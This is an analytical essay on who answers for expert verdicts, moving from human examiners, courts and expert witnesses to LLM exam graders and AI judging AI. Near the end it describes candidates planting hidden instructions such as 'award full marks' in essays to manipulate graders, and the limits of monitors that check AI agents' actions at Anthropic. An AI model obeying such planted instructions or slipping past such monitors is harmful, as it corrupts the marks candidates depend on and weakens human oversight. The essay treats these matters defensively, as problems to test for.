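How people prepare to justify their judgments depends on what they know about their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their views on controversial political issues. Participants who knew that their audience was liberal or conservative shifted their stated views towards it. Participants who didn't know what the audience thought considered more sides of the issue, as if preparing for objections from any direction. If they had already committed to a position, however, accountability mostly made them defend it. An examiner who knows that her team leader dislikes flamboyant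 essays can therefore satisfy him without thinking any harder about what mark each essay deserves.

Even people who do think harder can end up less accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had participants predict students' grades from relevant information, sometimes mixed with irrelevant personal details. The irrelevant details weakened the influence of the useful information, especially when participants expected to justify their predictions. Someone preparing to defend a judgement may feel she should consider everything in the file. An examiner in the same position might give credit for things the rubric rightly ignores.

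Accountability can also lead experts to avoid cases that might make them look bad. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied the public report cards that New York and Pennsylvania introduced for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. The report cards adjusted imperfectly for how ill the patients were, so a surgeon could protect her published death rate by turning down a patient whom the operation would probably have helped. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and outcomes got worse for sicker ones.

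### Answering for the process or for the outcome

The surgeons had to answer for how their patients fared (the outcome), rather than for how they decided whom to operate on and whether they operated properly (the process). A forum that judges only outcomes may punish a sound decision that turned out badly and reward a reckless one that turned out well.

Early experiments favoured process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students put money into a product that then did badly and decide how much more to invest. Students who expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision were less inclined to keep funding the product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who had to answer for their procedure gave better-calibrated probabilities, while answering for outcomes didn't help and in some respects did harm.

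In three studies by De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), participants learned to predict a score from several cues. Process accountability consistently helped when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the score, but it lost its advantage when the value of one cue depended on the others. People who expect to explain themselves tend to look for rules they can state, which works badly when the answer depends on the overall pattern. Making an examiner account for each point could therefore improve her marks on the factual criteria but not on whether the argument is sustained, which probably depends on the overall pattern.

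Forecasting tournaments allow a longer test with repeated feedback for each forecaster. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than those who answered for neither. Forecasters who answered for accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. But the process group shared more useful knowledge, which helped its readers. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge more effectively than the accuracy group.

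These results are consistent with the earlier experiments. A laboratory participant often makes a judgement in a single session and has little chance to learn from being told she was wrong, while a forecaster has months to learn from her scores. It seems sensible to hold experts accountable for outcomes when those outcomes are frequent and clear. An essay has no such outcome, so an exam board can only check whether the examiner followed a sound process or agreed with other examiners.

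### What German law requires of an examiner

Under German examination law, examiners are accountable mainly for the process they follow. The rules are based on the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation, so they apply to exams that control entry to one. Suppose the candidate wrote her essay to qualify as a history teacher.

The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) explained much of the system in *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (BVerwG, 2019), a judgment about a student interpreter. The court accepts that each examiner develops her own standard for a question from her experience and expectations, but she has to apply that standard to every script that answers the question. The law therefore tolerates some difference in strictness between examiners, which *Noise* calls level noise, but forbids an examiner from being stricter on one occasion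 than on another, which it calls occasion noise. A candidate who sees only her own script will struggle to detect either.

Because results depend so heavily on who marks, Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) requires exam rules to fix in advance how many examiners will take part and how they will resolve disagreements. The method they use can decide whether a candidate passes. If three examiners give an essay 14, 14 and 20 and the pass mark is 15, the candidate fails under a majority vote but passes if the marks are averaged, since the average is 16.

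Nagl explains that an examiner also may not mark a solution as wrong if the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if the examiner would have reached another conclusion. This rule protects the conclusion, but the examiner may still give few marks for a weak argument. She also may not count the same error twice. If the candidate misdates an ultimatum and then reasons correctly from the wrong date, she may not treat the later reasoning as a second mistake.

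The examiner must read and evaluate each script herself. She owes the candidate the essential reasons for the grade but doesn't have to justify every point. Constitutional law allows a second examiner to see the first one's grade before marking, according to Nagl, who also cites evidence that graders are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. The law therefore provides for a second reading but doesn't ensure that it is independent.

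If the candidate raises specific objections, the same examiners have to reconsider. The student interpreter had failed his last permitted attempt at an oral exam. He complained that the examiners had named three mistakes right after the exam but many more in their written reasons. He also said they had ignored what he did well and had applied an inflated standard because their institute professed a "claim of excellence". The university rejected his complaint without getting a response from all four examiners. The lower courts thought the written reasons were enough.

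The BVerwG disagreed, because giving reasons and reconsidering serve different purposes. The reasons enable the candidate to object, and only then can the examiners check their judgement against his objections. He doesn't need to prove anything at this stage, only to cast doubt on the reasons for a specific assessment, though a general complaint that the marking was too strict is not enough. Neither the university nor a court may screen the objections first and pass on only the good ones. By the time of the judgment, more than six years had passed and one examiner could no longer fully remember the exam, so the court ordered the university to let the candidate take it again.

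The court's reasoning suggests why the original examiners should reconsider their own marks. If a more lenient examiner re-marked only the scripts of candidates who complained, those candidates would gain an unfair advantage. The original examiner must therefore keep her standard, look again at the assessments that the candidate disputes and explain any that she upholds. This treats candidates equally but makes mistakes somewhat less likely to be found, since people who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it. Appointing several examiners from the start reduces this problem a little, because each has to reconsider independently.

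Courts have also ruled on how far reconsideration may go. *Globales statt konkretes Überdenken* describes a case in which two examiners raised their marks, then lowered them back to the original 6 points because they thought they could respond only to the candidate's specific objections. A court in Gelsenkirchen ordered the authorities to decide his result again on the basis of 7 points. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2024), the office that represents the state of Bavaria in court, the Federal Administrative Court has likewise ruled that examiners aren't limited to objections that would succeed on their own. Several weak objections may therefore lead an examiner to see a problem that none of them quite identifies.

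### Verdicts that nobody effectively questions

German courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. Nagl notes that for matters such as how persuasive or well structured an answer is, they ask only whether the examiner stayed within the limits of her discretion, for example by reading the whole script and ignoring improper considerations. American courts are similarly deferential. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges may not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that the faculty didn't exercise professional judgement.

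This restraint makes sense because a judge who overruled the examiner would be a novice overruling an expert. But it leaves the candidate with little outside protection against an examiner who reads every page and follows every rule but still judges badly.

Academic peer reviewers often answer only to an editor, because authors don't know who reviewed their paper. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) ran a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal* to test whether naming reviewers would help. They sent each paper to two reviewers, only one of whom would be named to its authors. The average quality of the reviews was almost identical, at 3.09 out of 5 for named reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones. However, 35% of the people asked to review under their own names declined, compared with 23% of the others. Walsh and colleagues (2000), in a trial at a psychiatry journal, found that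 signed reviews were somewhat better and more courteous. Naming reviewers may have little effect because authors learn whom to blame but still have little power to question the review.

Expert witnesses do face questions, since the opposing lawyer can cross-examine them, but the law has often protected them from later consequences. At Sally Clark's trial for murdering her two baby sons in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow told an English jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He got this figure from a chance of 1 in 8,543 for a single death:

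(1 ÷ 8,543) × (1 ÷ 8,543) ≈ 1 ÷ 73,000,000

At Sally Clark's 1999 trial for murdering her two baby sons, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. This figure assumed that the deaths were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. The jury convicted Clark, and she spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, mainly because another expert hadn't disclosed test results. The medical regulator struck Meadow off, but a High Court judge reversed the decision, partly because he held that witnesses were immune from such proceedings. The Court of Appeal rejected that immunity in 2006, though it still found that Meadow's errors didn't amount to serious professional misconduct. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the Supreme Court also allowed people to sue their own expert witnesses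 for negligence.

Defenders of immunity argue that experts who fear a lawsuit will refuse to testify or will slant their evidence to please their clients. The worry is reasonable, but immunity also removes one reason for an expert to check a calculation before giving it to a jury.

All these arrangements depend on somebody suspecting a mistake. A candidate who gets 25 for an essay worth 18 has no reason to appeal. If examiners seriously mismarked 100 of 1,000 essays, half too low and half too high, and a fifth of the candidates marked too low complained, only 10 of the 100 errors would be challenged.

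| | Marked too low | Marked too high |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors among 1,000 essays | 50 | 50 |
| Errors that complaints bring to light | 10 | 0 |
| Errors expected in a random check of 100 essays | 5 | 5 |

The complaints reveal as many errors as the random check, but a board that relied only on complaints would conclude that its examiners were too harsh. If it then told them to be more generous, overmarking would get worse and the board would receive no more complaints than before.

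### A ground for trust, or a remedy when trust fails

Accountability can compensate people after a bad verdict, and it can also give them some reason to expect a good one. Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's criticism and adjust what they do, and the experiments support him when people know about the scrutiny early enough. So the mother can treat the appeals system as some evidence that the examiner took care.

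How much evidence it provides depends on the chance that carelessness comes to light. Suppose an examiner is tempted to skim, 2% of candidates appeal and the panel recognises half of the skimmed scripts it sees. Her chance of being caught on any one script is then only 1%. If she skims 300 scripts, and the appeals are independent, her chance of being caught at least once is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On these invented figures, the system is a good reason to believe that the examiner doesn't habitually skim, but a poor reason to believe that she was careful with this essay. The panel must also be able to recognise a careless mark, which is harder than recognising an addition error.

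On Baier's account, counting on an examiner's fear of being caught is only reliance. There is more room for trust if the examiner accepts that candidates are entitled to an explanation and would want to correct an unfair mark even if nobody could punish her. A board can encourage this attitude by treating honest corrections as part of her job. If it counts every changed mark against her, she has a reason to defend her original mark of 18 even if the essay deserves a different one.

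A verdict that survives a challenge deserves more confidence only if the challenge could have overturned it. Suppose examiners who reconsider their own marks uphold 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones. If the mother first thought the 18 equally likely to be sound or unsound, learning that the examiner had upheld it would raise the odds that it was sound only to 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If the review were done by independent examiners who uphold 90% of sound marks and 30% of unsound ones, the odds would rise to 3 to 1. She should therefore ask the board who reviewed the essay and how often such reviews change a mark.

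## Who answers for a verdict given by a language model

Suppose the exam board now marks essays with the LLM grader. The grader gives the candidate 14 out of 30, an examiner approves the mark on screen, and the candidate loses her university place. In earlier years the board would have sent her complaint to the examiner who chose the mark. Now several people and companies have contributed to the mark, and each can truthfully say that others did the rest.

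### Following a contested mark

The model can generate an explanation, but the explanation may leave out something that influenced the mark. If a clerk runs the essay again, the model might give it a 16, but the new mark has no effect until someone with authority adopts it. The board can stop using the model, but the company that sells it would bear the loss.

The developer can describe how it trained the model and how well the model did on tests. It probably can't say why this essay got 14 rather than 17, and it has no power over the mark. The examiner can give her own reasons only if she read the essay and formed a view of it.

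| | Can it give the reasons? | Can it change the mark? | Can it bear a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It can generate reasons, which may be incomplete | No | No |
| The developer | Only general ones, about training and testing | No | Yes, through fines or lost contracts |
| The examiner who approved the mark | Only if she read the essay | Yes, if the board lets her | Yes, she can lose her contract |
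| The exam board | It knows the rubric, the prompt and its own test results | Yes | Yes, from a regulator or a court |

The exam board comes out best on all three questions, because it chose the grader and decided how to use it. But a board may not know who within it decided what. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent twelve weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Teaching experts and developers wrote the evaluation criteria together, then combined both groups' opinions with a language model's scores. If an exam board built its grader this way, it might be unable to name the person who decided to deduct three marks for a missing conclusion.

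### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is worse than poor record-keeping. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Applied to the essay, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system works out its own rules from data, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
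3. So nobody had enough control or foresight over the 14.
4. The system can't deserve blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame for the lost university place.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The second premise fits some machines better than others. Matthias was concerned with machines that can keep learning in use, so that earlier tests are little guide to their later behaviour. An LLM grader usually stays the same while it marks, unless somebody changes the model or the prompt. The board can test the version it will use, and it sees every mark before it releases the results. It can't tell by looking which marks are wrong, but the same is true with human examiners.

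The board can also foresee that the grader will harm some candidates without knowing which ones. If the board's tests suggest that the grader seriously mismarks 2% of essays and 50,000 candidates sit the exam, the board should expect about 1,000 bad marks. Similarly, we would still blame a factory for releasing poison into a river even if it couldn't predict which villagers would fall ill.

This supports the usual reply to Matthias, that whoever chose and deployed the system answers for that choice, even if no one controlled the individual verdict. We can ask whether the board tested the grader on enough scripts, knew about the 2%, and gave candidates a way to get mistakes corrected.

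The computer vision exam shows how much control the people who deploy a grader can have. Habibullah and colleagues traced the damage from their harsh preamble to two of its sentences. In two of the three models they probed, the sentence forbidding partial credit for code that didn't run was enough alone to stop the model from grading. An instructor might well not guess this from reading the sentence, but she would find out if she ran the grader on ten scripts and all ten got zero. What she could have foreseen therefore depends partly on how carefully she checked the grader.

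Smaller choices, such as how strictly a model is told to grade, also matter. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark the same discrete mathematics exam under a strict policy and a lenient one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals differed from the human totals by an average of 12.66 points under the strict policy and 8.00 under the lenient one. Every other configuration also came closer to the human marks under the lenient policy. But Gemini's correlation with the human totals fell from .58 to .34, so the lenient policy seems to have made its ranking of the students worse. These figures are rough because there were only 28 students. Still, someone has to choose between closer marks and a better ranking, and students are entitled to know who made that choice.

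If an exam board tested its automated grader thoroughly, published the error rate and offered appeals, and a candidate still got a wrong mark, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a conscientious examiner makes an honest mistake, so this isn't peculiar to machines. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes a gap in culpability from gaps in accountability and in people's sense of duty to prevent harm. A board that deserves no blame can still explain the mark and correct it.

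Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the arrangements people make while they develop and adopt a technology. This seems right for the grader. Nagl cites evidence that updates shifted a model's grading severity by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, which would be about four marks on the candidate's essay. If the contract specifies who must retest the grader after an update, somebody is responsible for that shift. Otherwise, the developer and the board can each claim that retesting was the other's job, but they created this gap by leaving retesting out of the contract.

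### Blame falls on the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person operating an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had made the situation hard to understand.

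The examiner who approved the 14 could easily end up in this position. Suppose the board pays her to approve 60 marks an hour. She has one minute for each four-page essay, too little time to read it. The board's records will show that a qualified historian approved the mark. If the mark proves wrong, the board can retrain or dismiss her and go on using the grader at the same speed.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The case fits Elish's problem only partly, because investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak supervision of the drivers, and someone who spends months watching a car drive itself will predictably stop watching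 closely.

Blame can also shift from people to the machine. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had submitted. After four days of protests, the government largely went back to the teachers' grades. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

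Ofqual's grading algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, as its designers intended, so a strong pupil at a weak school was always likely to be disadvantaged. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, while the education secretary stayed on for another year. People had chosen the formula and could calculate its effects in advance, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, only an argument about which of them should bear the consequences.

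### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Failing a professional exam would very likely count as a significant effect.

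An exam board may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if an examiner approves a language model's grade with one click, because of a 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her roughly how its scores worked but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank made the decision. If the court had agreed, the woman could have asked for an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

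Nagl concludes that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making a solely automated decision. Human involvement has to be meaningful, but how much review is enough isn't settled. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. An exam board would therefore need to keep the prompt and rubric it used for each essay. Sending the essay to an outside model also needs a legal basis, because exam answers and examiners' comments count as personal data.

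The EU's AI Act adds duties concerning the system itself, because it classes AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The company that supplies the grader must manage risks, document the system, log its operation and make it accurate and hard to manipulate. The board that uses it must appoint overseers with the competence and authority to intervene, keep the logs and tell candidates about the system. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a candidate may demand an explanation of the system's part in the decision. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

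The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human marker, and a supplier might argue that its system is one of them. Nagl thinks a system that proposes a grade is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, because the proposed grade shapes the decision even if an examiner reviews it.

The candidate may still get very little money. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine doesn't go to the candidate. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, then withdrew it in 2025. New EU product liability rules will cover software from December 2026, but they apply to injury, damaged property and lost data, not to a lost university place.

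Exam rules can be stricter than data protection law. Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its regulations. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents Britain's large exam boards, told teachers who mark coursework with AI tools that they must still review all the work and decide the mark themselves. Nagl points out that none of the exceptions in Article 22, including the candidate's consent, removes a German examiner's duty to evaluate each script personally.

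Nagl also argues that if a model's proposal shapes the marks, the exam regulations should state this, just as they must already fix the number of examiners. Candidates would then know the model's role before the exam and could challenge the arrangement rather than one mark at a time.

### How a scoring failure came to light

Massachusetts used automated scoring for the essays in its state school tests in 2025. According to NBC Boston's reporting that September, a teacher in Lowell read her third-graders' essays and noticed that the scores didn't match the writing. Her district raised the problem with the state, and Cognia, the company that ran the scoring, found that about 1,400 essays had the wrong score. It rescored them before the final results came out. The reporting doesn't establish that the scoring program was a large language model, but an LLM grader could fail in a similar way.

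People were supposed to be checking a tenth of the machine's scores. A random tenth should have included about 140 of the wrong ones, but in a state that tests several hundred thousand pupils, these would have been scattered among tens of thousands of ordinary cases, where they could pass for normal disagreement between markers. The teacher could notice the errors more easily than the checkers because she knew what her pupils could do and saw several odd scores together.

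The Lowell teacher could also read the essays. A candidate who gets only a total score, with no copy of her script, doesn't have that evidence, and neither does her teacher. The state's preliminary results probably helped too, because they gave schools time to object while the scores were still easy to change.

A computer program could detect some failures. In two of the computer vision runs, Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations that came with scores of zero. In 20% of the zeros in one run and 43% in the other, the explanation listed partial credit that the student had earned. A program that compared the points in each explanation with the score would have caught these contradictions before any student complained.

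### What a human signature is worth

The usual remedy is to have a person approve each mark. Its value depends on how often the person would notice a mistake.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to under 50%. An examiner's fifteen years of experience would probably protect her somewhat, but not nearly enough for her signature to guarantee that a verdict is correct.

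Professionals also follow an AI system on questions with more than one reasonable answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent's preference made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes, but the result casts doubt on whether the decisions were their own, as most people would have said they were.

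When an automated grader proposes a mark for an essay, the examiner reviewing it may look for reasons to give that mark, whether it is 14 or 20. High agreement between the grader and the examiners who approve its marks is therefore poor evidence that either is right, as it is when second markers have seen the first mark.

An examiner's approval can even make the marks worse. Suppose the grader seriously mismarks 50 of 1,000 essays, and an examiner who reviews all 1,000 corrects 20% of the bad marks but spoils 2% of the good ones. The examiner has then corrected 10 marks and spoiled 19.

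| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad marks the grader gave | 50 | 40 |
| Good marks the examiner spoiled | 0 | 19 |
| Total bad marks | 50 | 59 |

If she corrects a share *c* of the bad marks and spoils a share *f* of the good ones, review helps only when:

50 × *c* > 950 × *f*

So *c* has to be more than 19 times *f*. If *f* is 2%, she must catch 38% of the grader's bad marks to break even. This is harder with a better grader, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more good marks to spoil.

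A board can measure *c* by mixing some deliberately wrong marks with the grader's real ones, much as exam organisations already hide scripts with known scores to check their markers. If an examiner approves 16 of 20 wrong marks, her signature is weak evidence that a mark is right. Her working conditions may be more to blame than her ability, so the board should first check whether she does better with eight minutes per essay instead of one.

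Another option is to make the examiner decide before she sees the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including one where they had to decide first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A board that chooses software by asking examiners what they like may therefore end up with the version that leads them to approve the machine's answers without scrutiny.

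Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for a human overseer. He argues that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe while shifting responsibility onto front-line staff. His argument doesn't rule out all human review, since the results depend on how the review works. Nagl, for instance, reports that rechecking the US law school exams where a professor's marks and a model's differed most revealed errors by both. The professor had marked those exams without the model's help, so the disagreements provided new information.

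### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards a board can choose from catch different problems.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double marking | Bad marks, whether too high or too low | Biases that both markers share |
| A versioned rubric | Candidates marked to different standards | A bad rule applied to everyone |
| Logs | A changed model or prompt; an examiner who approves everything | Whatever nobody looks for |
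| A named owner | Jobs that everybody leaves to somebody else | Problems that never reach her |
| A human appeal | A bad mark that the candidate suspects | Marks that are too high |

Blind double marking does the most for accuracy, because an examiner who has not seen the grader's mark can disagree with it independently. It also saves the least money, because the board still has to settle disagreements and pay an examiner to read each essay, although it might not need to pay a second examiner. Letting the grader mark the easy cases alone may save less than expected. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human marking.

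A versioned rubric lets the board correct a mistake for every candidate. Suppose the examiners discover that the rubric gives no credit for blaming the war on Austria-Hungary. They write version 2, record the change and re-mark every affected script, including those of candidates who never complained. If they instead told the grader to be more generous from then on, candidates' marks would depend on when the grader reached their scripts.

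*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) has a language model translate a written rubric into a computer program. Anyone who can read code can see which rule took off a mark, change that rule and run the program again. The researchers noticed, for example, that one program set the maximum score at 20, although its parts added up to only 19. A candidate could contest an error like that without knowing any history.

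How well the programs judged depended on the task. On a set of arguments, the best program picked the better of two texts 91% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.5 judging directly. On health advice, the best program was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while GPT-5.5 was right 64% of the time. Dhole and colleagues also warn that visible rules are easier to game. If a program checked for the phrase "on the other hand", candidates would soon learn to write it. Code might be a good way to add up marks and check quotations, but it is hard to imagine a useful program for recognising a sustained argument.

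Nagl recommends that the grader quote the passage that earned credit for each criterion, and that a program check that the passage is really in the essay. If it isn't, the system has made an error, and the candidate shouldn't lose marks for it. He also wants graders tested before use on planted cases, such as essays that contain instructions to the model. In one study he cites, such hidden instructions worked in 56.9% of attacks on average across the rubric-based graders. A candidate who writes "award full marks" in white text is cheating, but a board that never tested for this would share the responsibility.

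Logs should keep the grader's original proposal along with every change an examiner makes and the reason for it. The board can then see whether an examiner who approved 500 marks in a row spent 40 seconds on each. Sapkota and Murshed also want such a record, and they want the software to compare similar answers and flag inconsistent marks for the instructor. They leave the instructor responsible for the final grades, which is fair if she has the time and authority to reject the model's proposals.

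Naming an owner is the easiest safeguard to set up and perhaps the easiest to fake. The title is no safeguard unless the owner can delay the results or switch the grader off, and someone else negotiated the contract with the supplier. An owner with those powers has a real choice, unlike the examiner with a minute per essay. Nagl gives a small example of how this might look. He acknowledges that language models drafted and edited text for his own paper and checked its citations. He then says that he read the sources, decided every claim and takes full responsibility, so readers who find an error know whom to write to.

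Appeals work best as a supplement to other checks, because candidates rarely complain about a generous mark. An appeal should go to an independent examiner who hasn't seen the original mark of 14 or the grader's explanation of it.

No study has yet tested a full set of these safeguards on exams that count. According to Nagl, nobody has established whether examiners notice when a model gives a confident but wrong assessment of a law exam. He thinks the evidence supports using models to grade practice essays and to assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when credit is at stake.

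### When there is no student to complain

In Massachusetts a teacher noticed the mistake because she cared about her pupils' scores. When a developer uses a language model to grade another model's answers, nobody is in a similar position to contest a grade. The developer may be pleased with high scores, and customers who later rely on the product never see the grades.

*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* describes a failure that can go unnoticed. If the judge's prompt resembles the prompt that produced the answers, the judge tends to have the same blind spots. Suppose a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a judge built on the same model recognises only a quarter of those failures. If the judge makes no other mistakes, the developer's dashboard will show a success rate of 97.5% when the true rate is 90%.

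According to the essay, no better rubric or cleverer prompt can solve this. That may be too strong, because some LLM graders with detailed rubrics have matched human markers. But people wrote many of those rubrics, which is close to the essay's recommendation. Under that proposal, a human expert lists the information a good answer must contain, the model only checks whether each piece is there, and the expert answers for the standard. By the essay's own account, it is hard to keep experts from rubber-stamping a machine-written list, so the problem of rubber-stamped verdicts recurs with the standard.

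Scale makes this problem worse. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

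Those figures don't show how many bad decisions the monitor let through. To estimate that, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the decisions it allowed. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three up to about 0.1% could still be bad, or a million in a billion. Most of those would presumably be trivial, but to rule out serious ones the company would need a far larger sample or a way to review the riskiest actions first.

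### Anthropic's index of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index rates kinds of work on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

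Anthropic's own models rated how much of the company's AI R&D work Claude had led, so Claude was in effect judging its own role. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

Deciding whether a task counts as "collaborates" or "leads" is a judgement, like marking an essay. Suppose the true shares were 18% at AL4 and 72% at AL3, and the rater mistook one in nine of the AL3 tasks for AL4. That would move 8% of the work up a level and produce the published 26%. Unless little of the work was at AL3 in February, the same error rate would have raised that month's figure too, so it couldn't explain the rise since then by itself. But the trend could be misleading if the rating model or its instructions changed between the two months, so a checker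 would want to run the same rater on work from both.

It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want the number to be too high or too low. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's warnings about the pace of AI development, but it could also bring unwelcome attention from regulators. Looking for a conflict of interest, as is usually advised, therefore gives a reason to have someone else check the figure but doesn't show how to correct it.

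An employee could check some of the ratings against what she remembers doing, but outsiders need Anthropic to give them access. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could apply blind double marking to a random sample of tasks, rating them without seeing Claude's ratings and then comparing the results.

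METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already had unusual access to Anthropic. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup is different from the share of the work Claude leads, since Claude might lead many tasks that people would have finished just as fast. Much of the evidence on both is inside the company.

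Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

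METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, is an outsider's public review of what Anthropic said in August about its own models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but it disagreed in part because it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

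METR is close to what Bovens calls a forum, since it can ask for explanations and pass judgement. It can't fine Anthropic or order it to change a rating, and it saw the evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. Any consequences would have to come from customers, governments or the company itself, who would be acting on a report with much of the evidence missing. They are in the position Hardwig described, relying on METR's reasons for its view of Anthropic's reasons. METR was willing to disagree about the threshold, which is some evidence that it would have reported a higher risk if it had found one.
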